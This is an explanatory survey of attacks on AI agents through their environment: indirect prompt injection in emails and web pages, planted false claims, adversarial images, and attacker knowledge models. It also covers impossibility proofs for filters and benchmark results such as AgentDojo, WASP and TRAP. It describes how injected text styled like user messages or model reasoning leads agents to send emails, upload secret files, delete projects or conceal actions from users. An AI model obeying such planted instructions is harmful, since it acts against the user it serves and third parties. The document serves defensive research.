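# Attacks on AI Agents Through Their Environment: The Evidence on Attackers Without Access to the Model

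## How an agent can be attacked through what it reads and sees

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly reads its surroundings, chooses an action, and carries it out through tools or a body. The tools may be a mail program, a web browser or a command line, and the body may be a robot or a car. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that goes wrong may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

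Other people write most of what an agent reads, including emails, web pages and code in shared repositories, which may have hundreds of contributors. Any of these people can try to change the agent's behaviour by changing only what it reads, sees or hears, without breaking into the company that runs the model. Such an attempt is an environment-mediated attack, and the place where the attacker's content reaches the agent is the attack's entry point.

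### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a mailbox. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Other products differ in the details but work in much the same way.

Suppose a user has a mail assistant and twelve unread emails. Eleven are from colleagues and customers, and one is from a stranger who sells office plants.

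1. The user types a request: sort these emails and list the ones that need an answer today.
2. The harness assembles a prompt, which is one long text. It holds the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, the request, and some first observations about the surroundings. Codex adds the current folder, for instance; a mail assistant might add the date.
3. The model processes the prompt and either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. Here it requests the first email.
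4. The harness carries out the call.
5. The harness appends the result, in this case the text of the email, to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The cycle goes back to the third step and continues until the model writes an answer for the user.

The stranger's words enter at the fifth step, when the assistant opens the twelfth email. From then on, they are in the same prompt as the user's request. In Codex, each new prompt contains the full previous one, so text the agent read early is present at every later decision until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a stranger's content can enter these notes in one session and take effect weeks later in another, without either session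 looking unusual.

The prompt carries labels that distinguish its sources. OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, with system first, then developer, user and assistant, and tool results arrive as a separate type of item. Chu ranks the environment last among the parties whose instructions an agent should follow. But the loop does not enforce that order, so whether the model follows it depends on its training.

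*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. The attacker can influence only the observations, and cannot alter the request, the developer's instructions, the tools' code or the model. An entry point is viable if the attacker can write to it and the agent reads it during the task. A comment field or the body of an email may qualify, but an identification number or a timestamp normally will not, because it has no room for free text. Of the 191 simulated environments generated for the paper, 88 had a viable entry point along the task's path. When a stranger emails a mailbox managed by an AI assistant, the stranger controls the subject line, the body and any attachment. If the assistant sorts messages by subject line alone, it never reads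 the body, so an attack placed there cannot work.

An attack can also spread beyond the agent that reads the malicious content. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) note in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that other agents may reuse the first agent's summary or extracted data and so come under the attacker's influence too.

### Instructions, false information and misperception

The plant seller wants to be on the list of urgent emails. As attacks go this is a mild one, but it will do.

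One way is to include a sentence telling the assistant to list the offer as urgent. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read while doing someone else's task. The term dates from February 2023. Programmers had been discussing "prompt injection" since the previous year, but they assumed the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed, on Bing's chat assistant among other systems, that an outsider could steer a model by leaving text where it was likely to retrieve it. Some of the attackers in the paper wait for a search to turn up their page, while others, like the plant seller, send the text themselves. The paper also observed that the method takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The US government's Center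 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "agent hijacking".

The email might instead contain no instruction, only a false claim that the office's current plant contract expires at midnight. The assistant then does what the user wanted, because an expiring contract does need an answer today. A filter that searches incoming text for commands would not catch this email.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied this second kind of attack on agents that check factual claims and follow citations. They planted false passages among the search results. When three in ten passages were false, the agents gave wrong verdicts in more than half of the cases they decided. All the agents ran on models from 2024. The researchers also built loops of fabricated citations, in which an agent used up its allotted steps going from one non-existent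 paper to the next. Such a loop works even if the agent adopts no false belief about the subject. *AgentLSD* (2026) reports a related set-up, with fixed decoys inside hacking exercises where an agent has to find a hidden string. The true solution still worked, but the experimenters did not warn the agents that some of the other leads were decoys.

Instructions and information can be hard to tell apart. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list that other people can edit. Each item is an instruction from someone else that the user has approved in advance. The same line in the plant seller's email would not have that approval. Judging whether a text is an injection therefore requires knowing what the user asked for.

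Third, the attacker can target the agent's perception. Suppose the assistant also processes pictures, and the seller attaches a photograph of a fern, altered so that the vision component classifies it as an overdue invoice. The picture contains no command and no false statement that a human reader could find; the error occurs before the assistant starts reasoning. The classic examples are physical. An adversarial patch, for instance, is a printed pattern that makes a vision system misperceive an object such as a road sign. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports that Google DeepMind researchers compare the protection of web agents with a self-driving car's ability to reject manipulated signs. If someone holds up a board with readable words and a robot obeys them, however, the attack is physical prompt injection and belongs in the same group as the sentence in the email,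 because the robot's vision system has read the words correctly.

These attacks differ from a user's own attempt to misuse a model. If the owner of the mailbox tells the assistant to send abusive letters to every contact, the user is the attacker, the victims are other people, and the assistant should refuse. When the plant seller attacks, the user is the victim and has made an innocent request, so the assistant should carry on with the sorting and ignore the interference. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate risks, and there is some evidence that a model's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other. The researchers ran twelve models through four benchmarks that covered misuse, injection and the pursuit of goals in unintended ways. The resulting rankings barely agreed, with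 a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The comparison is small, but it is a reason to be wary of studies that pool both kinds of attacker into a single figure.

A few cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues mention attackers who trick users into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The user enters the text, but the attacker is still an outsider.

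### What an outsider knows, owns and spends

"No access to the model" is an imprecise phrase. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the attacker can influence retrieved content and tool results but has not obtained the model's weights, poisoned its training data, entered the running program or edited the developer's instructions. The weights are the numbers set during training. An attacker who has them can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output, and use these to search systematically for an effective text. Without gradients, an attacker has to rely on trial and error.

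Two of these exclusions are only partial. An outsider cannot change the developer's instructions but can sometimes read them. OpenAI, for example, publishes Codex's instructions along with its code. Some developers also release their models' weights, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that full access is the default for models such as Qwen and Gemma. An attacker with no access to the victim's computer may therefore have a complete copy of the model that the victim's agent uses.

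An attacker with "no access" to the model can also become a customer. The plant seller can subscribe to the same mail assistant, connect it to a mailbox of invented emails, and watch what it does. Attackers can be divided into four kinds by how much of this they can do.

| Attacker | Must know | Must own | Must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing about the particular agent | A place for the content, such as an email account or a web page | Little: the cost of sending or hosting |
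| Informed | The product, the likely task and the available tools | The same | Some time on research |
| Rehearsing | The same, plus whatever practice reveals | Also a copy of, or an account with, the same product | The price of the product, and hours of trial and error |
| Full-view | The target's conversation and the result of every attempt | A view into the target's session, or a test that supplies one | In a test, only effort; outside one, probably a separate break-in |

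*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) considers a blind attacker, who plants content but has no control over whether or when an agent reads it. *AttriGuard* describes a similar "realistic attacker," who does not know the user's task and cannot see the session. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), by contrast, knows which agent it faces, can inspect the public tools, and revises its attempts based on earlier responses, but cannot see the model's internals or private instructions.

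Attackers have a full view of the conversation mostly in tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's response. In one scenario, similar to the mailbox here, a user wants to know about urgent emails and the attacker controls a marketing email. The attacker's goal is to have the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A real sender of marketing email would not know that the deadline message existed. Dziemian and colleagues call their conditions "more permissive than typical real-world conditions" and their results an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. That bound is less firm than it sounds, because a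 real attacker sees less but may have more time than the contest's three weeks, and may be able to send a second email that builds on the first.

An experiment by CAISI suggests that not knowing an agent's task hinders attackers less than one might hope. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attacks that CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in a simulated office. They developed the attacks on some office tasks and tested them on others, where the success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, which they had not been designed for. Practice with the model seems to have made up for not knowing the task. Attacks developed on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer, but they do so unevenly. *Insights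 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also from CAISI, reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round.

Studies make assumptions about how much of the environment an attacker controls, as well as what the attacker knows, and some assume a lot of control. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the attacker can rewrite the results that tools return. They acknowledge that this is most feasible where an agent picks up third-party tools or draws on content that users contribute, less so for web search, and least for an agent confined to a fixed set of services. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects that earlier work in which the attacker could change anything overstates what real attackers can do. A test by the security company Gray Swan, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes,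 has a stricter rule that any malicious stranger must be able to reach the entry point in some reasonable way. The plant seller meets this rule by sending one email, but would need much more access to rewrite the other eleven.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. These two definitions can give very different figures.

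The contest's success rate depends on what is counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts, which is the kind of rate Dziemian and colleagues report, or 12.8% of submissions. Participants successfully attacked all thirteen models at least once. The rate also depends on how success is defined. In most of the contest's scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened, so an attack did not count as a success if the agent took the harmful action and then mentioned it to the user.

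A low rate can also mean that the agent never met the attack. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment with fabricated citations, the agent running on Llama-3-70B hardly used its tools and entered the trap in 5.6% of runs, apparently the best result of the five. Only eight runs got far enough to count as a real trial, and the agent entered the trap in seven of them. Many tests, including the contest, avoid this problem by placing the content where the agent is sure to read it. That is sensible for measuring a model, but such tests measure only the probability that an agent does what the attacker wants once it has read the content. A blind attacker's chance of success is that probability multiplied by the probability that the agent reads the content at all.

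Then there is repetition. Let p be the probability that one attempt works. If attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each email had a hypothetical 2% chance of success (p = 0.02), an attacker who sent fifty would have a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once.

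Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can mislead badly. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a harmful program, and found an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. With p at 57% and k at 25, the formula gives almost 100%. Most of the gap is likely due to differences between the tasks. Some attacks may work nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition adds little to either. If the mail assistant never opens attachments, the fiftieth attachment will fail like the first. The formula therefore overstates the effect of repetition when it is applied to an average of attacks with different chances of success.

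Attempts can also change each other's odds. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees results and revises the text to suit the particular model or defence, which raises p from one try to the next. A plant seller who sends fifty strange emails in a week may trigger a spam filter or irritate the user, which lowers p. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand people who all use the same assistant, the attempts are nearly identical, so a text that fails in one mailbox will probably fail in most of the others. The average number of successes per mailing may be the same as for a thousand independent attempts, but it is more likely to come from many mailings that achieve nothing and a few that work almost everywhere.

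## Theory: why agents take data for instructions, and whether that can be prevented

The harness that runs the mail assistant has a record of which words came from the plant seller, because it fetched them. But the model receives the whole prompt as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers, and the labels that mark who wrote what are tokens too. From that sequence the model computes a probability for each possible next token, using the same weights throughout. An ordinary model doesn't have separate parts for executing commands and storing text, so there is no part to which a rule such as "never execute this passage" could be applied.

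Training models to respect the ranking behind the labels helps, but *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this ranking is only a preference and doesn't strictly separate instructions from data.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers had met a similar problem in databases. A website that looks up customers might build its query, in the database language SQL, by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a ready-made command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it treats any SQL the visitor typed as a name to look up, whether or not anyone has recognised the attack.

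The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once made the same comparison, suggesting in 2023 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future," according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

In December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries work because databases already treat commands and values differently. In a language model there is only ever a "next token", so training, marking and filtering all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C prefers to call the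 model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He therefore advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

This advice is sound, but the premise that a model handles only tokens doesn't prove that instructions and data can't be separated. A computer's processor also handles only numbers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recalls that engineers added the separation later, with hardware that lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. Language models lack such a boundary because of how people build them today, and somebody might build them differently. According to the same paper, this is hard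 because a processor always enforces the boundary, whereas a model does so only with some probability, and an attacker can search for the exceptions.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the boundary a formal definition. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, whose output is a probability distribution over texts. Then they take a probe x, a short text that reads like a task, and compare what happens when it sits in the data with what happens when it sits in the instruction:

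sep_p(g) = E₍s,d,x₎∼p [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here + joins two texts, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over examples drawn from a distribution p. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model because the set of possible outputs is far too large, so the researchers look for a telltale word instead. In one of their examples, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" wouldn't normally appear in a sentiment analysis, so if it does, the model has answered the probe. The practical separation score is based only on the probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction, and is the share of these that it doesn't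 answer when they are in the data. Utility is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. If a model answers eight of ten probes in the instruction, and six of those eight in the data as well, its separation is 2/8, or 25%, and its utility is 80%.

The early 2024 version of GPT-4 did about that badly, scoring 20.8% on separation and 83.3% on utility. The nine models in the study ranged from 13.3% to 73.2% on separation. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which block of text to obey raised its separation score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Extra training raised the seven open models' average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50%.

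These models are now outdated, but the measure is still useful if its two limitations are kept in mind. First, a model can score well because it is incompetent. Gemma-2B reached 92.4% with the help of explicit rules, but its utility was 15.3%. Second, the probes are trivia questions that are not worded to deceive. A model that scores 95% still answers about one stray question in twenty, and that rate is not an estimate of how often it would follow instructions an attacker had worded carefully.

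The larger or newer models in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data, perhaps because they were better at doing two tasks at once. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) similarly describes larger models as less robust to harmless clutter such as to-do notes and formatting hints. So the failure can occur without an attacker. In an example from Zverev et al., an assistant is told only to summarise a coworker's email, but the email asks the recipient to confirm that it arrived, and the assistant sends the confirmation.

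### Labels, style and the source of a text

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside the models to find out why role labels do not do more to prevent prompt injection. They took ordinary passages from the web, wrapped each one in the label of every role in turn (system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply, tool result), and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity.

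They then wrapped real users' messages in the label for tool results, much as an agent might receive an email that sounds like a request from the user. The classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. In these models, sounding like a user leaves much the same trace as carrying the user's label. The style, which an attacker controls, affected the classification more than the label, which the developer controls.

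The trace also predicts what an agent will do. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text and 70% of the time when it looked most like it. A chat experiment with harmful requests gives better evidence of cause. Its attack text imitated the model's own reasoning, and rewording that text to remove the imitation while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

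From this they conclude that today's models resist injection by memorising known attacks, and do not really track where a text came from. This is a broad conclusion to draw from internal measurements of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. If it holds for the largest models too, good scores on familiar attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones.

One response is to build the label into every token of data, so that other text cannot outweigh it. In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list for every token of data by a fixed quarter turn, so that each pair of numbers (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The seller cannot undo the rotation, because it happens after the email is sent. The change raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models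 trained with ordinary markers, mostly with little loss of utility. Without any training against attacks, it also lowered the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another.

These were small models answering single questions, but the result is evidence that something can be done inside the model. It also shows why this protection still falls short of a database's. The rotation marks the data perfectly, but the model still follows some of the instructions in it, because the later layers have learned from examples how to treat marked data, whereas a database has that treatment written into its program.

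### When an outsider's instruction deserves to be followed

If a future design separated instructions from data perfectly, the plant seller could still lie about the contract. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the point more generally: hostile data can end up in an agent's tool calls even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

Perfect separation would also make the agent less useful. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that lets nothing in an email affect its actions will ignore genuine approvals along with forged ones. Similarly, a robot that ignored all writing by strangers would ignore warning signs.

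One account uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can try to falsify any of these, and an agent often cannot check them.

From here they prove a small theorem, which the plant seller can illustrate. Suppose the assistant may renew contracts, and an email states that the office manager has approved the renewal of the plants. In one state of the world, w⁺, the manager did approve it. In another, w⁻, the seller made it up. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both states, it must renew with the same probability p in both. Its chance of falling for the attack is then p, and its chance of wrongly refusing a genuine approval is 1 −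 p. Since

p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. Training cannot help, because no amount of reasoning will find a difference that the observations do not contain.

Asking the manager would help, though. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem is conditional and that a trustworthy check removes the ambiguity. They argue only informally for their bolder claim, that attackers can always invent a context the available checks do not cover.

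In the paper's main experiment, an attacking model wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. Unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of cases. With feedback and up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three parallel runs, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The experiment fits the theorem imperfectly, because the two states of the world could be distinguished. The user had authorised only reading, and the false approval arrived inside the email, so a program that tracked where each text came from could have told the difference. The assistant was also instructed not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the obvious check. The experiment does show that a low success rate on fixed emails is weak evidence of security against an attacker who can revise them.

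### Limits on filters

A developer might put a filter in front of the model instead of changing the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no such filter works for every model, assuming that the filter runs much faster than the model, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that time-lock puzzles exist. The first assumption is reasonable, since a filter as powerful as the model would take as much computation to run, and someone would also have to establish that it could be trusted.

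A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, but whoever set the puzzle knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 4. They then only need to calculate 2⁴ = 16. With very large numbers, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

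In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted text looks random, so it can replace the random choices a text generator makes when picking words, and the result reads like an innocent prompt. A model with enough computing time recovers the encrypted text from the prompt, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and carries it out. The filter, which has less computing time, cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

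Ball and colleagues discuss harmful requests from users, but their proof does not depend on who wrote the text, so it applies equally to emails. The result is limited because they prove only that some model defeats the filters, and they built that model for the purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. Unlike their model, an ordinary mail assistant does not search its emails for puzzles. A company can conclude that no fast filter is guaranteed to work on every model, and still hope for one that works well on the model it has.

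For injected content, a lack of context is probably a more pressing problem than a lack of computing power. A filter that reads only the email cannot work out what the user asked for, no matter how long it runs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority to act that the user had not given. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59. These low scores are unsurprising because the emails were deliberately written without the vocabulary that such classifiers look for, but attackers can write their emails the same way.

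Filters can also check the model's output. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters cannot always work either, even with more computing power than the model. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and they grant that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Some harmful actions by agents are easy to recognise. For example, a payment to an unknown account is visible in the tool call. It is harder to tell from a list of urgent emails that the agent has wrongly moved up an offer for plants.

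*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) derives an impossibility result in another way. It considers wrappers that rewrite each input before the model reads it. Each input x has a danger score f(x) and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves all safe inputs unchanged, that both wrapper and score are continuous (small changes in the input produce only small changes in the result), and that the space of inputs is in one piece. Then some input z with f(z) = τ must also pass unchanged, because there are safe inputs arbitrarily close to z. The wrapper leaves those inputs unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too.

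The proof relies heavily on its assumptions, including continuity. Text does not vary continuously, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a filter that rejects some emails makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. The paper also has a version for finite sets of inputs, in which a complete defence must lose information by mapping different inputs to the same output. Replacing every detected attack with the same blank notice loses information in this way, but few users would miss it. An input exactly on the threshold also poses little threat, and the paper needs further conditions to show that a whole region of inputs stays above the threshold.

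### From "no guarantee" to "no solution"

Each of these theorems shows that every defence of a certain type fails on some model, some input or some pair of situations. People often go on to say that prompt injection cannot be solved, which is a different claim. David C writes more carefully that attacks "may never be totally mitigated". Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, write that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which is a judgement about present methods and leaves room for better ones.

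The theorems do not rule out that training could make failures rare. A worst-case result is compatible with one failure in two attempts or one in a billion, and most users would accept one in a billion.

But attackers look for the rare failure rather than picking emails at random, and an attacker who rehearses in private can discard a thousand attempts that didn't work and send only the one that did. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know who is searching and how long they can continue. The reply still holds in a modified form, because a defence that raised the number of attempts needed to find a working attack from ten to ten billion would be enough for most purposes without refuting any theorem. Cryptography works the same way, and the puzzles of Ball and colleagues can be solved, but only slowly. However, cryptographers have tested the difficulty of their problems for decades,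 while the theoretical work on injection offers no comparable lower bound on the effort needed to find an attack.

Designers can get guarantees if they give something up. If the agent can verify every claim that bears on an action, the dilemma of the two indistinguishable states disappears. If the program around the model blocks an action regardless of what the model outputs, no email can cause that action. David C cites a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. After opening the seller's email, the assistant could then do no more than the seller is allowed to do. This protects the mailbox but not the list of urgent emails, where the plants may still come first. Tracking where data came from can support finer rules, though this somewhat limits what the agent can do.

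One cannot derive from these results how often agents fail in use. The theorem about the two states, for instance, fixes the sum of two error probabilities but not the share of claimed approvals that are forged. If one in a thousand is forged, an assistant that believes them all makes one mistake per thousand. Attackers determine that share, and they may well send more forgeries once they learn that the assistant believes them.

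## Benchmark experiments in simulated workplaces and websites

Theory doesn't establish how often agents fail, so researchers measure it. They build a simulated mailbox or online shop, plant an attack in it, and let an agent work there. A benchmark is a fixed set of such trials that anyone can run on any model. Li and colleagues list 40 benchmarks for the safety of agents' behaviour, 38 of which appeared after 2023.

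### AgentDojo, the model case

AgentDojo, released in 2024, simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team's chat channels. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that every trial pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. In one trial, the user asks who else will be at a networking event, and the attacker wants the agent to email an outside address.

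1. The benchmark fills the simulated calendar and mailbox with invented entries and writes the attacker's text into one of them. It has marked slots for this, in places where an outsider's words would normally turn up.
2. The agent receives the user's request, looks up the event, and so reads the planted text.
3. When the agent stops, a short program inspects the simulated office. If the email has gone to the outside address, the attack has succeeded. The benchmark also checks whether the user's task got done.

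There are over 900 such pairings. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, because an agent that can't do a task when the user asks for it can't be tricked into doing it either.

The automatic check avoids the mistakes made by language-model judges, which many benchmarks use instead to read the transcript and decide whether an attack succeeded. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini predict from an agent's first response whether an attack would succeed, its predictions for one small model matched the program's results only 53% of the time.

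*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an average attack success rate of about 22% for AgentDojo and 30% for the basic version of InjecAgent, both benchmarks from 2024. Li and colleagues cite a range of 24% to 47% for GPT-4 on InjecAgent. These scores are too old to serve as estimates for a current product.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

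An attack on a web agent can fail simply because the agent gets lost in a site's menus and forms. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) counted these failures separately. It used working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and of a forum like Reddit, and allowed the attacker only what any registered user can do, such as opening an issue or posting a comment. The user gave the agent an easy task, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker had one of 21 goals, ranging from posting an insulting comment to deleting the user's project.

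The attacks were fixed, hand-written texts. One version assumed that the attacker knew exactly what the user had asked for, which is more than an informed attacker would know, and another did not. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the model, agents began to follow the attack in 16% to 86% of trials but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". It is poor security because it weakens as agents become more capable.

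Korgul and colleagues' TRAP benchmark avoids the problem by counting a single click. The researchers planted a button or link in copies of six sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's page. They argue that the click is decisive because the attacker then controls what the agent reads next. That is reasonable, but a click is a much less serious outcome than a deleted project.

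Six models released between February and August 2025 each ran 630 combinations of task and attack. Of the 3,780 runs, 948 (25%) ended in a click. GPT-5 had the lowest click rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its 17% click rate is weak evidence that it resists attacks. In another 639 runs, the agent read the planted text and then used up its 35 permitted steps without finishing.

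The main test assumed an attacker with almost no information about the user. The texts were generic and didn't mention the user's task, although the researchers did put them where the agent was likely to look. In a smaller test, they simulated an attacker who knew the task by rewording at most a fifth of the text to mention it. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task.

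TRAP also provides evidence on whether attacks transfer between models. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 89% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, whereas only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should practise on the most robust model. But the asymmetry is partly arithmetic, because both percentages count the same 71 attacks, out of 80 that worked on GPT-5 and 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The data do show that the two models' weaknesses overlap heavily and that few of GPT-5's are unique to it.

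### Shops and the people who sell in them

Outsiders can add content to many parts of an online shop. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a simulated shop and recorded 3,168 runs under attack. In 1,872 of these, the attacker could write only reviews, ratings and sellers' product information. In the other 1,296, the attacker altered the user's own request, which is not an attack through the environment.

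These attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The models were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The attacker was informed enough to use texts that suited the shopping task but did not rehearse on the models under test, because the researchers had selected the texts in pilot runs on two other models. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the attacks' success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one in BrowserUse, so a model's score in one agent may be a poor predictor of its score in another.

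The benchmark, called StakeBench, also records whom each attack harms. Attacks on other sellers, for example by distorting reviews, worked most often. Attacks on the user worked about half the time, but fewer than one in five of those runs disrupted the user's own task, so a customer who checks only that the order went through would miss most of them.

Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. The agents bought the attacker's preferred product in 71% and 79% of runs when it belonged to the category the user was shopping for, but in only 31% and 28% when it belonged to another category. This is a problem for any defence that looks for actions unrelated to the user's request.

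Wang and colleagues also found a version of the masking in WASP. One attack succeeded against BrowserUse in 71% of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97% of runs that started at the planted text. The difference came mostly from runs in which the agent failed before reaching the attack.

In a small side experiment, agents choosing between three packs of a soft drink picked the largest 10% of the time. When the researchers added false promotional claims to that pack's photograph and changed nothing else, the agents picked it 77% of the time. Giving the pack a low customer rating reduced this to 23%, but in a real shop the seller may be able to influence the rating too.

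*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines proactive agents, which make recommendations without being asked each time and can consult the user's notes and history. The attacker is a company that controls only the text about its own product. It knows nothing about the user and can't read anything private.

The company can use the same text for every user because the agent fills in the personal part. The text directs the agent to bring up the product, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. Everything the agent says about the product may be true, and the user still makes the decision.

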